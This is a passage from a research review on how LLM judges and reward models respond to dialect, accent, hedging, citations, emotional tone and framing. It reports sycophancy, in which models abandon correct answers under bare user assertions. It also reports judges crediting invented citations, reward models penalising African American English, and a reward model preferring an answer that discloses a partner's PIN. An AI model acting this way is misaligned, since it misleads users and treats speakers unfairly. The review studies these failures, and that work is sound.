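One study did include words about honesty. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) took 260 of the same tweet pairs and added versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured the probability ten open models gave to adjectives describing the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate, including "trustworthy", "reliable" and "corrupt". When the speaker was a possible tenant, positive adjectives were on average about 20% less likely after AAE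 than after standard American English, and "trustworthy" and "reliable" fell markedly.

The results for Pidgin are harder to interpret. "Corrupt" became 68% more likely, which fits a stereotype of Nigerians as fraudsters. But "reliable" also became about 41% more likely, compared with 11% for "unreliable", a pattern that a general distrust of Pidgin speakers would not produce. The models used fewer negative words for Nigerian Standard English than for standard American English, so they were not simply reacting to signs that the speaker was Nigerian.

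These effects are also small. Across the three housing situations, *d* for negative adjectives was 0.18 for AAE and 0.12 for Pidgin. As a baseline, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect statements with trivial preferences, such as liking red or blue. The dialect shifts were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as those for these preferences. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so they may not be fully representative, although two native speakers checked them.

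Dialect bias also occurs in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects with standard German translations. They showed ten models a dialect writer and a standard German writer and asked them to divide adjectives, and then jobs, homes and other options, between the two. GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education in more than 95% of its decisions. Because the model was forced to choose, this result shows a consistent bias but not necessarily a strong one.

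The models only partly reproduced human stereotypes. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendlier than speakers of standard German. The models more often linked dialect with unfriendliness when dividing adjectives between the writers, but they followed the human pattern when deciding which colleague would suit each writer.

Two studies compared models with people directly. In one, *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026), 1,536 people and six models rated the writers of emails on a five-point scale. Some emails were by learners of Japanese, and the others were the same emails rewritten by native speakers. People rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status (intelligence, competence and education) and 0.49 lower for warmth.

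All six models also rated the learners lower on all three measures. GPT-5.4, the newest, had a status gap of 0.62 points, slightly larger than the human gap. Warmth is the most relevant measure because it averaged ratings of "trustworthy", "approachable" and "considerate". Every model's warmth gap was smaller than the human one. The largest was 0.38 points, and GPT-5.4's was about 0.2. Orita and colleagues do not report trustworthiness separately. The native speakers may have made the emails more tactful as well as more correct, and tact is a good reason to rate someone as considerate.

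*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a youth variety that mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan migrants. The models had to match Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names typical of people with and without a migration background. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is fully stereotypical, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 0.80 and Qwen3-30B 0.05.

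That association may only reflect knowledge of who uses Straattaal. The models' ratings of the variety itself are a better measure of prejudice. People rated it 44 points below standard Dutch on a 100-point scale, whereas the average gap was about 10 points for GPT-5.1 and 6 for Claude. These averages understate the gap under ordinary prompts because they include prompts that told the models to answer as Straattaal users, which made the models prefer Straattaal.

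### Whether naming the dialect weakens the bias

Naming a dialect might reduce a judge model's bias against it. Hofmann and colleagues' results seem to support this. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive associations, such as "brilliant", but their strongest associations with African American English (AAE) were all negative. Unlike its predecessor GPT-3, GPT-3.5 had been trained on human feedback. It described African Americans more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect were not clearly better.

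Later studies found the reverse. In the German experiments, telling the models that a writer used a dialect usually produced more bias than showing them the dialect. This was true of 88% of the significant differences in the decision task. Kondapally and colleagues found that such labels widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when the models compared tweets side by side. But when the models rated tweets one at a time, the labels made little difference overall, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B were somewhat less biased with them.

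In the Dutch study, labels raised the models' bias scores by 0.36 but had no effect on people. But the people had little room to become more biased, since 100 of their 160 sets of answers were fully stereotypical.

Much of this disagreement arises because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the others named a language variety. Developers train models not to disparage racial groups, but Bui and colleagues point out that safety work has largely overlooked dialect. A model may therefore have learned to be more careful with the term "African American" than with "Bavarian dialect".

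The label experiments also differ in design. Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect text with a label, leaving the model only the label to judge from, while Kondapally and colleagues added labels to the tweets. Oldenhof and colleagues labelled both the names and the words, which made the intended matches obvious. None of these studies compared a race label, a dialect label and no label on the same texts. There is not yet any good reason to expect that telling a judge "this witness speaks AAE" would make it fairer.

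### Reward models

Developers use reward models' scores to train other models, so a bias in a reward model can spread to them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects* (2025), using 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark that pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They translated the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) with software that applied ten grammar rules and then changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. They also used 2,365 AAE texts from people's tweets and speech, each paired with a standard English version written by a person.

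The table gives the average and range across the 17 models. For the preferences, a positive *d* means the models gave standard English higher scores.

| Test | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when prompts and answers are in AAE | −4 points | −7 to −1 points |
| Preference for standard English, software translations (*d*) | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Preference for standard English, human-written pairs (*d*) | −0.07 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
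| Preference for a standard reply to an AAE prompt (*d*) | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Preference for a standard reply to a standard prompt (*d*) | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. It fell on AAE text for all 17 models, significantly for 12 of them. The models must have become worse at telling the answers apart, because both answers were in AAE and an equal penalty for the dialect would have left their order unchanged. In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the exchange was in standard English, but in AAE it preferred an answer that gave the PIN as "1234".

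The second test compared standard English and African American English (AAE) versions of the same answer, and all 17 models scored standard English higher. But this preference nearly disappeared in the human-written pairs, where six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues suggest that these pairs gave unusual results because they had no prompts and were mostly social media posts, unlike the text reward models normally score.

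The software may also have produced odd text that the models scored lower for reasons unrelated to dialect. AAE speakers rated the respelled sentences only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one translated answer contained the word "uploat". The human-written pairs could be skewed the other way, because their AAE text was the original and the standard version was translated from it. So it's unclear how much reward models penalize AAE as people actually write it.

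In the last two tests, the reward models favoured standard replies whichever variety the user wrote in. Training on such scores would teach a model to answer AAE speakers in standard English. Some AAE speakers might prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The study cannot show whether dialect affects how a reward model assesses truth, since an answer on this benchmark may be preferred because it is more helpful or safer.

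### Accents in recorded speech

Models that take audio directly can react to an accent, which a transcript would remove. The accent could affect the model's assessment of the speaker or the quality of its answers.

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of the first effect. The study tested 12 audio models on recordings of 406 people, with six native languages among them, reading the same English paragraph. The models had to invent a story about the speaker, suggest hobbies, cast the speaker in a film, profile them as a shopper or review them as a job candidate. The study measured how much the answers differed between accents, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100.

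The average was about 12 for hobbies but only 2.3 for the job review, where one model showed a significant difference. In a second set of recordings, with 24 speakers, more models showed significant differences in the job review, but the average was again about 2. These results are mildly reassuring because the job review is the task most like a formal verdict. But none of the speakers was a native English speaker, so the study could not test whether models favour native accents. Its measure also shows only that answers differed, not which accents fared worse.

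Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) report the second effect in *The Voice Behind the Words*. They used voice cloning to ask three speech models the same questions in six accents, and collected 2,880 replies. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated the replies without being told which accent had prompted them. Its scores out of five did not differ significantly by accent. When it compared replies in pairs for helpfulness, however, the replies to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192. Eighteen human raters saw a clearer difference and rated the replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly less helpful than those to American voices.

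The replies were about equally polite to everyone. The less helpful ones were mostly generic and short, so a user who saw only their own reply would have no reason to suspect bias. But each accent had only one male and one female voice, so the models may have reacted to those particular voices rather than the accents. The human raters also ranked the replies to Indian voices highest, which doesn't fit a simple preference for native accents.

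*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that models also give simpler, more readable answers to questions written in African American English (AAE). The gap grew when the researchers used a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety measures, while accuracy fell by only 1%.

Accent can thus change how a model describes a speaker and how well it replies. Neither study had the models judge whether the speaker was telling the truth.

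### Prejudice or poor comprehension

A model might rate AAE speakers lower because it has learned a prejudice or because it has trouble understanding them. These causes would usually affect a judge's verdicts differently. A judge that understands a witness but distrusts her dialect would demand more evidence, which raises its threshold for believing her. If it misreads her claim, it will check the wrong thing against the evidence, which lowers its sensitivity. The distinction isn't perfect, because a judge might also treat difficulty understanding a speaker as a sign of falsehood, as Lev-Ari and Keysar thought their human listeners did.

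Models understand some dialects less well than standard English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used software to rewrite test questions in six varieties of English without changing the answers, and tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. On yes/no questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 5 to 17 points when the questions were in African American English or Singaporean English.

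That range overstates the harm because it counts answers that went from right to wrong but not the reverse. Across all the rewritten yes/no questions, accuracy fell by about 2 to 6 points. Judging by the figures, rewriting in AAE turned about 10 of every 100 Gemma 2B answers from right to wrong and about 6 from wrong to right. Much of the change was therefore instability, which would still be a serious fault in a judge.

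A few grammatical features cause much of the drop in accuracy. Pan and colleagues examined three: "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there". Each accounted for at least 45% of the lost accuracy on the questions where it could occur.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models tended to continue AAE text in standard English, and that the strongest trigger for this switch was negative concord, the use of two negatives to express one. Misreading negative concord could be especially harmful in a lie detector. A witness who says "I ain't seen nobody" means that she saw no one. A model that treats the negatives as cancelling out would interpret her statement as an admission that she saw somebody, and might then flag her for contradicting herself.

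Still, poor comprehension cannot easily explain all of the bias. If it were the main cause, bias should shrink as models get better at understanding dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at processing AAE but more prejudiced against its speakers. Bui and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of the same models on German dialects. When the models made decisions based on dialect text, the larger version was more biased in all 22 comparisons where the difference was significant.

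Both teams also checked whether models are biased against any nonstandard text. Hofmann and colleagues found that neither noisy text nor other dialects, such as Appalachian English, produced the same pattern as AAE. Bui and colleagues corrupted about half the words in the standard German texts, and for every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against dialect than against the corrupted text. This is good evidence that the bias is not a general reaction to errors, but weaker evidence that it is not a comprehension problem, because random typos may be easier to interpret than an unfamiliar dialect.

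Abdullah and Orji offer some evidence for the comprehension explanation. They found a correlation of 0.92 between a variety's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability, and its association with negative adjectives. But the correlation rests on only four varieties, and one of them, standard American English, has a bias of zero by definition. Poor comprehension alone also doesn't easily explain why a model would associate AAE speakers with "shady" and Pidgin speakers with "foreign". Prejudice and poor comprehension probably both contribute, but these studies can't show how much each does.

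### Whether dialect changes what a judge believes

No published study appears to have given a model true and false statements in two dialects and compared its verdicts. In the closest work, Velutharambath and colleagues tested models on honest and deceptive arguments in English and German. They found similar patterns in both languages, although prompts for step-by-step reasoning often led to many more false accusations in German. But different people wrote the English and German arguments, and comparing two standard languages reveals little about a stigmatised dialect.

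The trait studies cannot fill this gap. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people heard a Black speaker give an alibi and found him less trustworthy and more criminal when he used AAE. This suggests that negative trait judgments might lead to disbelief. However, the Italian listeners studied by Lorenzoni and colleagues judged the speaker separately from the claim, and a model might do the same.

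An experiment to settle the question would need statements that researchers know to be honest or deceptive, such as accounts of what people did during a staged event. Half the speakers would use AAE and half standard English, and people fluent in both would translate every statement into the other variety. Each variety would then contain half the translations, which avoids the problem with the human-written pairs in the reward-model study. Each judge model would receive one version at a time and judge whether the speaker was lying. In separate prompts, it would judge whether the claim was true and paraphrase the claim, which would reveal misreadings.

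Some of the lies would have to be detectable. If the text gives no sign of who is lying, the judge's sensitivity starts near zero, and poor comprehension cannot lower it much further. Researchers could give the judge a file of facts about the event that contradicts some of the lies. They should also include standard English versions with enough errors that the judge misunderstands them about as often as the AAE versions.

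If the model is prejudiced against African American English (AAE), it will call more AAE statements lies, whether or not they are honest, even when it restates them correctly. Its threshold for calling a statement a lie will change, while its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell lies from honest statements, will stay the same. If the problem is comprehension, sensitivity will fall for the AAE statements and about as much for the versions with errors, and the mistakes will cluster in the statements the model misread.

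The experiment can be small. In the invented example earlier, a higher threshold raised the share of honest speakers disbelieved from 31% to 42%. With about 290 honest statements in each variety, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size at the usual 5% significance level, even if the analysis ignored the pairing of statements. Presenting the same statements side by side afterwards would show whether direct comparison magnifies disbelief as it magnified the trait ratings.

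## Same claim, different confidence, polish or framing

Anyone can delete "I think" from an answer, pad it out or attach a citation, which is easier than changing dialect. A judge model that responds to such changes treats cautious speakers unfairly and gives everyone else an easy way to win its approval. Researchers test for this much as they test for dialect bias, by keeping the claim fixed and changing the wording around it. In many of these tests, the judge also assesses whether the claim is right, which is more direct evidence of what it believes than its ratings of traits such as intelligence.

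### Hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark with 2,000 answers to factual questions from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. People had marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o added epistemic markers to the answers, drawn from the 20 expressions of certainty and 20 of doubt that models use most. Each judge model received a question, a reference answer and one version of the chatbot's answer, and labeled that version correct or incorrect. In a second test, the judge received one right and one wrong response to an instruction, without a reference answer, and had to pick the right one.

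The table shows what happened when an answer expressed doubt. The first two columns cover GPT-4's answers. In the last column, only the right response of the pair is hedged.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain → hedged | Right response picked, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
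| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

Four of the five judges accepted hedged answers less often, whether right or wrong, which mostly reflects a change of threshold. If wrong answers are treated as lies in the formulas given earlier, GPT-4o's threshold measure *C* moved from 0.27 (a lean towards belief) to −0.29 (a lean towards disbelief). Its sensitivity (*d*′) also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.8. GPT-4-turbo was the exception when judging single answers, but like the others, it picked the right response less often when that response was hedged.

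Any comment on certainty seems to have counted against an answer, expressions of doubt most of all. Most judges also marked answers down slightly for phrases such as "very confidently", and in the pairs all five favored a correct response most when it made no comment on certainty.

People seemed to ignore the markers. Nine annotators, three for each version, checked 100 answers against the references and were right 87.3% of the time for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Since most of the answers in the benchmark were right, a penalty like Llama-3-8B's would have lowered that figure sharply. This result is compatible with the finding that people think less of hesitant speakers, because an annotator comparing an answer with a reference has little need to form an impression of the speaker.

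Some of the penalty EMBER reports for hedged answers may come from the wording of its hedges. One sample answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" but then answers the question. A judge that rejects it may be misclassifying it as a refusal, which is a different mistake from penalizing uncertainty.

A later study shows how much the wording of a test can matter. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote a right and a wrong answer to each of 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. Each answer had an assertive and a hedged version, for 5,120 items in total. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and it always had a reference answer.

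In a five-question pilot, the judge accepted 19 of 20 right answers (95%) when they were assertive and 12 of 20 (60%) when they were hedged. But some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, and the judge may have misread them. After Datta and Baitalik repaired the templates and added more questions, the judge accepted 99.84% of the assertive right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones.

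The judge still preferred assertive answers when it compared answers in pairs. When both answers were right, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called the other four ties. It could call any pair a tie, and did so for 89% of the pairs in which both answers were wrong. Correctness still mattered more than assertiveness. When a hedged right answer faced an assertive wrong one, the judge chose the right answer 1,277 times and the wrong one twice.

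The pilot is a reason to be cautious about small tests that rely on translated templates, but it does not account for EMBER's results, because EMBER used English answers that people had checked for naturalness. EMBER also differs from Datta and Baitalik's benchmark, which used mild hedges such as "I think" and "probably", and short answers that either matched the reference or plainly did not. EMBER's answers were often harder to compare with the reference. One said that jelly beans became associated with Easter in the early 20th century, while the reference said the 1930s. A small shift in the threshold for accepting an answer changes many more verdicts on answers like that than on clear matches or mismatches.

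*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) supports this explanation. It added an assertive tone or extra words to one of two answers and found that pairwise choices flipped more often than scores did. When the worse answer was the assertive one, the judges' pairwise accuracy fell substantially, especially if the two answers were close in quality. Confidence therefore appears to work as a tie-breaker, which does more damage when more cases look like ties to the judge. Many will look that way to a judge with no reference answer and little knowledge of the subject. No one appears to have published a rerun of EMBER on the judge models of 2026.

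### What a hedge conveys

Style is harder to separate from substance in a job interview. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven open models score hedged and confident answers to 100 interview questions for software engineers on a five-point scale. The hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28, so hedging lowered scores by about 20%. The paper reports 25.6% because it measures the gap against the lower average. Every model scored the hedged answers lower, and Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap, at 1.3 points.

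Part of this gap may be justified. When asked about balancing several projects, the hedged candidate says they try to prioritise by urgency and impact while keeping track of deadlines. The confident candidate says they use task management tools, set clear priorities and allocate time efficiently. The confident answer contains an extra detail, and "I try to" claims less than "I do". Still, the models' written reasons suggest that tone affected how they judged ability. Llama-3.3-70B credited the candidate with at least basic technical competence in 2 of 11 hedged interviews and 7 of 11 confident ones.

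Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging as a marker of gender because women hedge more in job interviews, but the difference in the corpus they cite is small (22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men). A penalty for hedging would therefore hurt cautious candidates of both sexes much more than women as a group. The hedging penalty was also more general than the penalty for a foreign style of writing. When the researchers removed "a" and "the" from answers, as many learners of English do, only four of the seven models changed their scores significantly.

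To treat hedges fairly, a judge has to know how much doubt they express, and that may vary between languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini phrase correct answers at four levels of confidence in seven languages. Seven to ten native speakers of each language then gave lower and upper bounds for how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was. Averaged over all four levels, the bounds were 39% and 61% in English, 47% and 69% in Italian, and 34% and 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence in the least certain phrases, while Japanese speakers perceived less in the most certain ones.

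These differences may come partly from the phrases themselves, because GPT-5 mini could have chosen stronger wording in Italian than in Japanese. Either way, a judge model that interpreted every language by English standards would misjudge how sure some speakers sound. The study measured only people's perceptions, so it doesn't show whether judge models make this mistake.

Judge models interpret hedges differently from people. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) compared models' ratings of how decisive a text sounds with average human ratings, and found a correlation of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for GPT-5. The ratings are clearly related, but only loosely for a judge that has to tell "probably" from "almost certainly".

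### How a calibrated answer loses

Suppose two models each assign a 60% probability to a bridge having opened in 1931. One answers "I think it was 1931" and the other answers "It was 1931." The answers are equally correct because they make the same claim, but the first is more honest about the uncertainty. A pairwise judge that behaved like GPT-4o-mini in Datta and Baitalik's test would nearly always choose the second.

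Now suppose the models give the same answers to 100 questions. They are 95% sure of 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 60% sure of the other 40, of which 24 are right. The calibrated model hedges those 40 answers, while the overconfident model never hedges. If the judge prefers the more assertive answer and picks at random when the two are identical, the overconfident model wins 70 comparisons to 30. The gap is smaller when the judge sees one answer at a time. At GPT-4o's acceptance rates in the table above, the judge would accept about 73 of the calibrated model's answers and 78 of the overconfident model's.

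A score that takes stated confidence into account would reverse the ranking. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If "I think" conveys 60%, the hedged answers have an average score of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

If the plain wording conveys 95%, the same answers without hedges score

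0.6 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.95)² ≈ 0.36.

In this example, the hedged answers are right 60% of the time and the first model's plain answers 95% of the time, so a judge that lacks the facts should trust the hedged answers less. But when deciding which model answered better, the judge should not treat the hedge as a defect, because that penalises the first model for disclosing a doubt that the second model shares but hides.

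EMBER shows how much expressions of doubt can distort a judge's ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's responses, it won only 22.8%. The doubt was artificial and appeared in every response, so the win rate of a model that hedged only when unsure would probably fall less.

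The problem is serious for developers who want models to express uncertainty, since models already tend to express too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that models favour decisiveness over hedging, including a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also describes a training method that makes hedges match a model's actual confidence more closely. A developer who used a judge like those in EMBER to compare models could mistake that improvement for a decline.

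Newer models can also give useful information about their own uncertainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash were well calibrated on science questions and school mathematics. But when a prompt imposed penalties for wrong answers, the models still answered questions they should have declined. When a model gives a doubtful answer instead of abstaining, a hedge may be the reader's only warning.

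### Length, citations and tone

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a framework called CALM to measure 12 kinds of bias in judge models. For most of them, the judge first chooses between two answers. GPT-4o then rewrites one answer according to an instruction, such as to lengthen it without adding information, and the judge chooses again. The robustness rate is the share of pairs in which the choice stays the same:

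*RR* = (pairs with the same choice before and after the change) / (all pairs).

For a baseline, CALM presents each original pair twice and records the share of unchanged choices, called the consistency rate.

The table gives the percentage of choices that stayed the same. The columns for length, flawed reasoning and emotional tone use math and science questions, where one answer was clearly better. The citation column uses pairs from human preference data and has its own baseline.

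| Judge | Baseline, factual | Longer answer | Flawed reasoning | Emotional tone | Baseline, preference | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0 | 91.5 | 96.9 | 65.3 | 85.6 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 97.7 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| GLM-4 | 97.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 67.9 | 88.4 | 79.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.9 | 95.2 | 98.5 | 66.0 | 91.5 | 86.5 |
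| Qwen2-72B | 99.4 | 88.4 | 93.5 | 65.1 | 90.4 | 77.9 |

Length had a fairly small effect on these pairs, and not always in the expected direction. The robustness rate counts changes in either direction, so it does not show whether a judge prefers long answers. When Ye and colleagues made answers longer still, some judges favoured them and others penalised them.

Invented citations changed more choices for some judges. The share of choices that stayed the same fell 24 points below baseline for ChatGPT and 14 for GPT-4o. It fell one point for GPT-4-Turbo, which is well within chance for a test with 150 pairs. Fake books and quotations swayed the judges more than fake web addresses did. In the written reasons that Ye and colleagues examined, the judge openly favoured answers with citations. A real citation can be evidence because it commits the writer to something a reader can check, but a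 judge that cannot look up the source gives an invented book the same credit as a real one.

These figures don't show that citations are more persuasive than length because, as Ye and colleagues point out, the preference pairs were closer in quality, which makes any change more likely to tip the choice. Assertive wording followed the same pattern.

The results for flawed reasoning are hard to interpret. CALM uses this test to find judges that overlook logical errors and look only at the final result, and it counts an unchanged choice as a success. But if the flaw is in the answer the judge had already rejected, both a careful judge and a careless one will keep their choice. If the flaw is in the preferred answer, a careful judge might have good reason to switch. GPT-4o's 98% rate of unchanged choices therefore doesn't show that it noticed the errors.

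Emotional wording had the largest effect on the factual questions. The judges tended to prefer the unemotional answer, so they did worse when the better answer was emotional and did better when the worse answer was emotional. Fear had the strongest effect and cheerfulness the weakest. Emotion is irrelevant and perhaps odd in an answer to a mathematics problem, but an honest witness may have good reason to sound afraid, so the same habit would be more troubling in a judge of testimony.

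CALM's 12 biases do not include formatting or jargon, two other kinds of polish that could make a weak answer look expert. All six judges also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Consensus, prestige and "we"

A writer can also present a claim as accepted, admired or shared. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, took 191,817 claims from two fact-checking datasets and used a small Llama model to restate each one in five ways. For the claim "Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas", the consensus version began "It is widely acknowledged that" and the authoritative version cited an unnamed expert. Vaughan was described as renowned in the prestige version, legendary in the emotional one and "blasting onto the music scene" in the sensationalist one. A second model checked that the main claim had not changed.

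In 2,400 human judgments, framing affected how often people accepted false claims but had no clear effect on how often they accepted true ones. The effects were strongest among people who said they knew the topic well. They were more confident than others and worse at rejecting false claims, accepting 66% of those in the original wording.

De Lima and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to check the claims. Their aim was to simulate people's reactions to misinformation, but the results also show how framing can affect a model used as a judge. For false claims in their original wording, the model gave "supported" an average probability of 0.53. This rose to 0.57 with an authoritative framing, 0.59 with an emotional one and 0.62 with a consensus one. It fell to 0.50 with a prestige framing and 0.43 with a sensationalist one.

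The model judged sensational claims less accurately, despite the lower figure for them. Its balanced accuracy fell from 57% to 51%, so it was probably rejecting more true claims as well. It judged poorly under every framing, which may have let wording influence its judgments more.

The framings also differ in how much information they give a judge. Calling a guitarist legendary gives no evidence about where he was born, but "it is widely acknowledged" means that other people believe the claim, which would be evidence if the phrase were used reliably. In this collection the phrase introduces true and false claims alike, but a judge that sees one claim at a time has no way to detect that.

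Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, studied a closely related problem, in which the user makes the claim. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. The researchers asked 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, both alone and with a right or wrong suggestion from the user. They framed the suggestion in 21 ways, for instance as coming from an expert, or as something the user was "very sure" or "not very sure" of.

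The framing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had by far the strongest effect. When X was wrong, average accuracy fell from about 57% to 28%. Attributing X to an expert was the next most damaging, lowering accuracy by 16 points. Suggestions the user was unsure about had the least influence, whether right or wrong.

It is sensible for a model to give less weight to an unsure user. A user's expertise should matter too, since it is evidence and the word "we" is not, but accuracy varied by at most two points between users who claimed expertise in the subject, claimed it in another subject or denied having any. However, Seo and colleagues caution that "What do we think?" may change the task, because a model could take it as a request to report the group's stated opinion. Repeating X would then be a fair answer.

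On average, the models abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion 20% of the time, and a wrong answer for a right suggestion 53% of the time. Larger models were better at resisting wrong suggestions. Some of the apparent errors are debatable. One of the questions on which models gave way most often was what sort of creature a water moccasin is. For questions like this, the suggestion was sometimes a broader or narrower category than the expected answer, such as "reptile" or "viper" instead of "snake".

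### The same rebuttal in conversation and side by side

How a disagreement is presented to a model can matter as much as its wording. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, then showed one model the other's answer and reasoning in two ways. In the conversational version, they presented the text as the user's reply to the model's own answer. In the judging version, the model saw both answers together and had to choose the more accurate one.

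Across eight models, the models sided with the rebuttal 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time when judging side by side. The gap was widest for Llama-3.3-70B, which gave up its own correct answers 80.3% of the time in conversation and 43.4% of the time as a judge. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 23.5% in conversation and 13.4% as a judge. GPT-4o-mini was the only model that yielded more often when judging.

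Wording made an even larger difference when the user gave no reasons. When the user asked models to assess a rival answer and weigh it against their earlier analysis, they switched 24.1% of the time. When the user just said "The answer should be C", they switched 84.5% of the time, far more often than when the user supplied a full argument. Some models may have taken the blunt version as an instruction or a correction from an answer key, and gone along with it without being persuaded.

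Kim and Khashabi's figures can also be used to separate the models' threshold for giving way from their sensitivity to whether a rebuttal was right. The models adopted right rebuttals more often than wrong ones in every format. With the blunt assertion, they adopted 92.9% of the right ones and 75.7% of the wrong ones, a *d*′ of about 0.8. In the side-by-side format, the rates were about 56% and 31%, a *d*′ of about 0.6. When the user gave a bare answer and asked the models to assess it, *d*′ was about 0.5. These are rough values from averages over eight models, but they suggest that the format mainly changed the threshold and had much less effect on sensitivity.

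As in the invented example earlier, accuracy barely changes when the threshold does. About half of the models' original answers were right, so the models would end up right about 62% of the time with the side-by-side format and about 59% with the blunt assertion, even though the blunt assertion made them abandon three-quarters of their correct answers.

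## Same statement, different named source

An invented citation in an answer can lead a judge to approve it, and so can an attached label such as "written by a human expert". The effect of a label is easy to isolate because researchers can change the label without changing the answer. It is harder to decide how a label should affect the verdict, because a source's identity, unlike a dialect, is often evidence about a claim.

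### Nationality and machine authorship

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, *Science Advances*, November 2025) tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short opinion statements on each of 24 contentious topics, from pandemic lockdowns to the war in Ukraine. Each then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The prompt either mentioned no author or attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

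When no author was named, the models' average agreement with the statements was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge, though it was lower on Taiwan's sovereignty.

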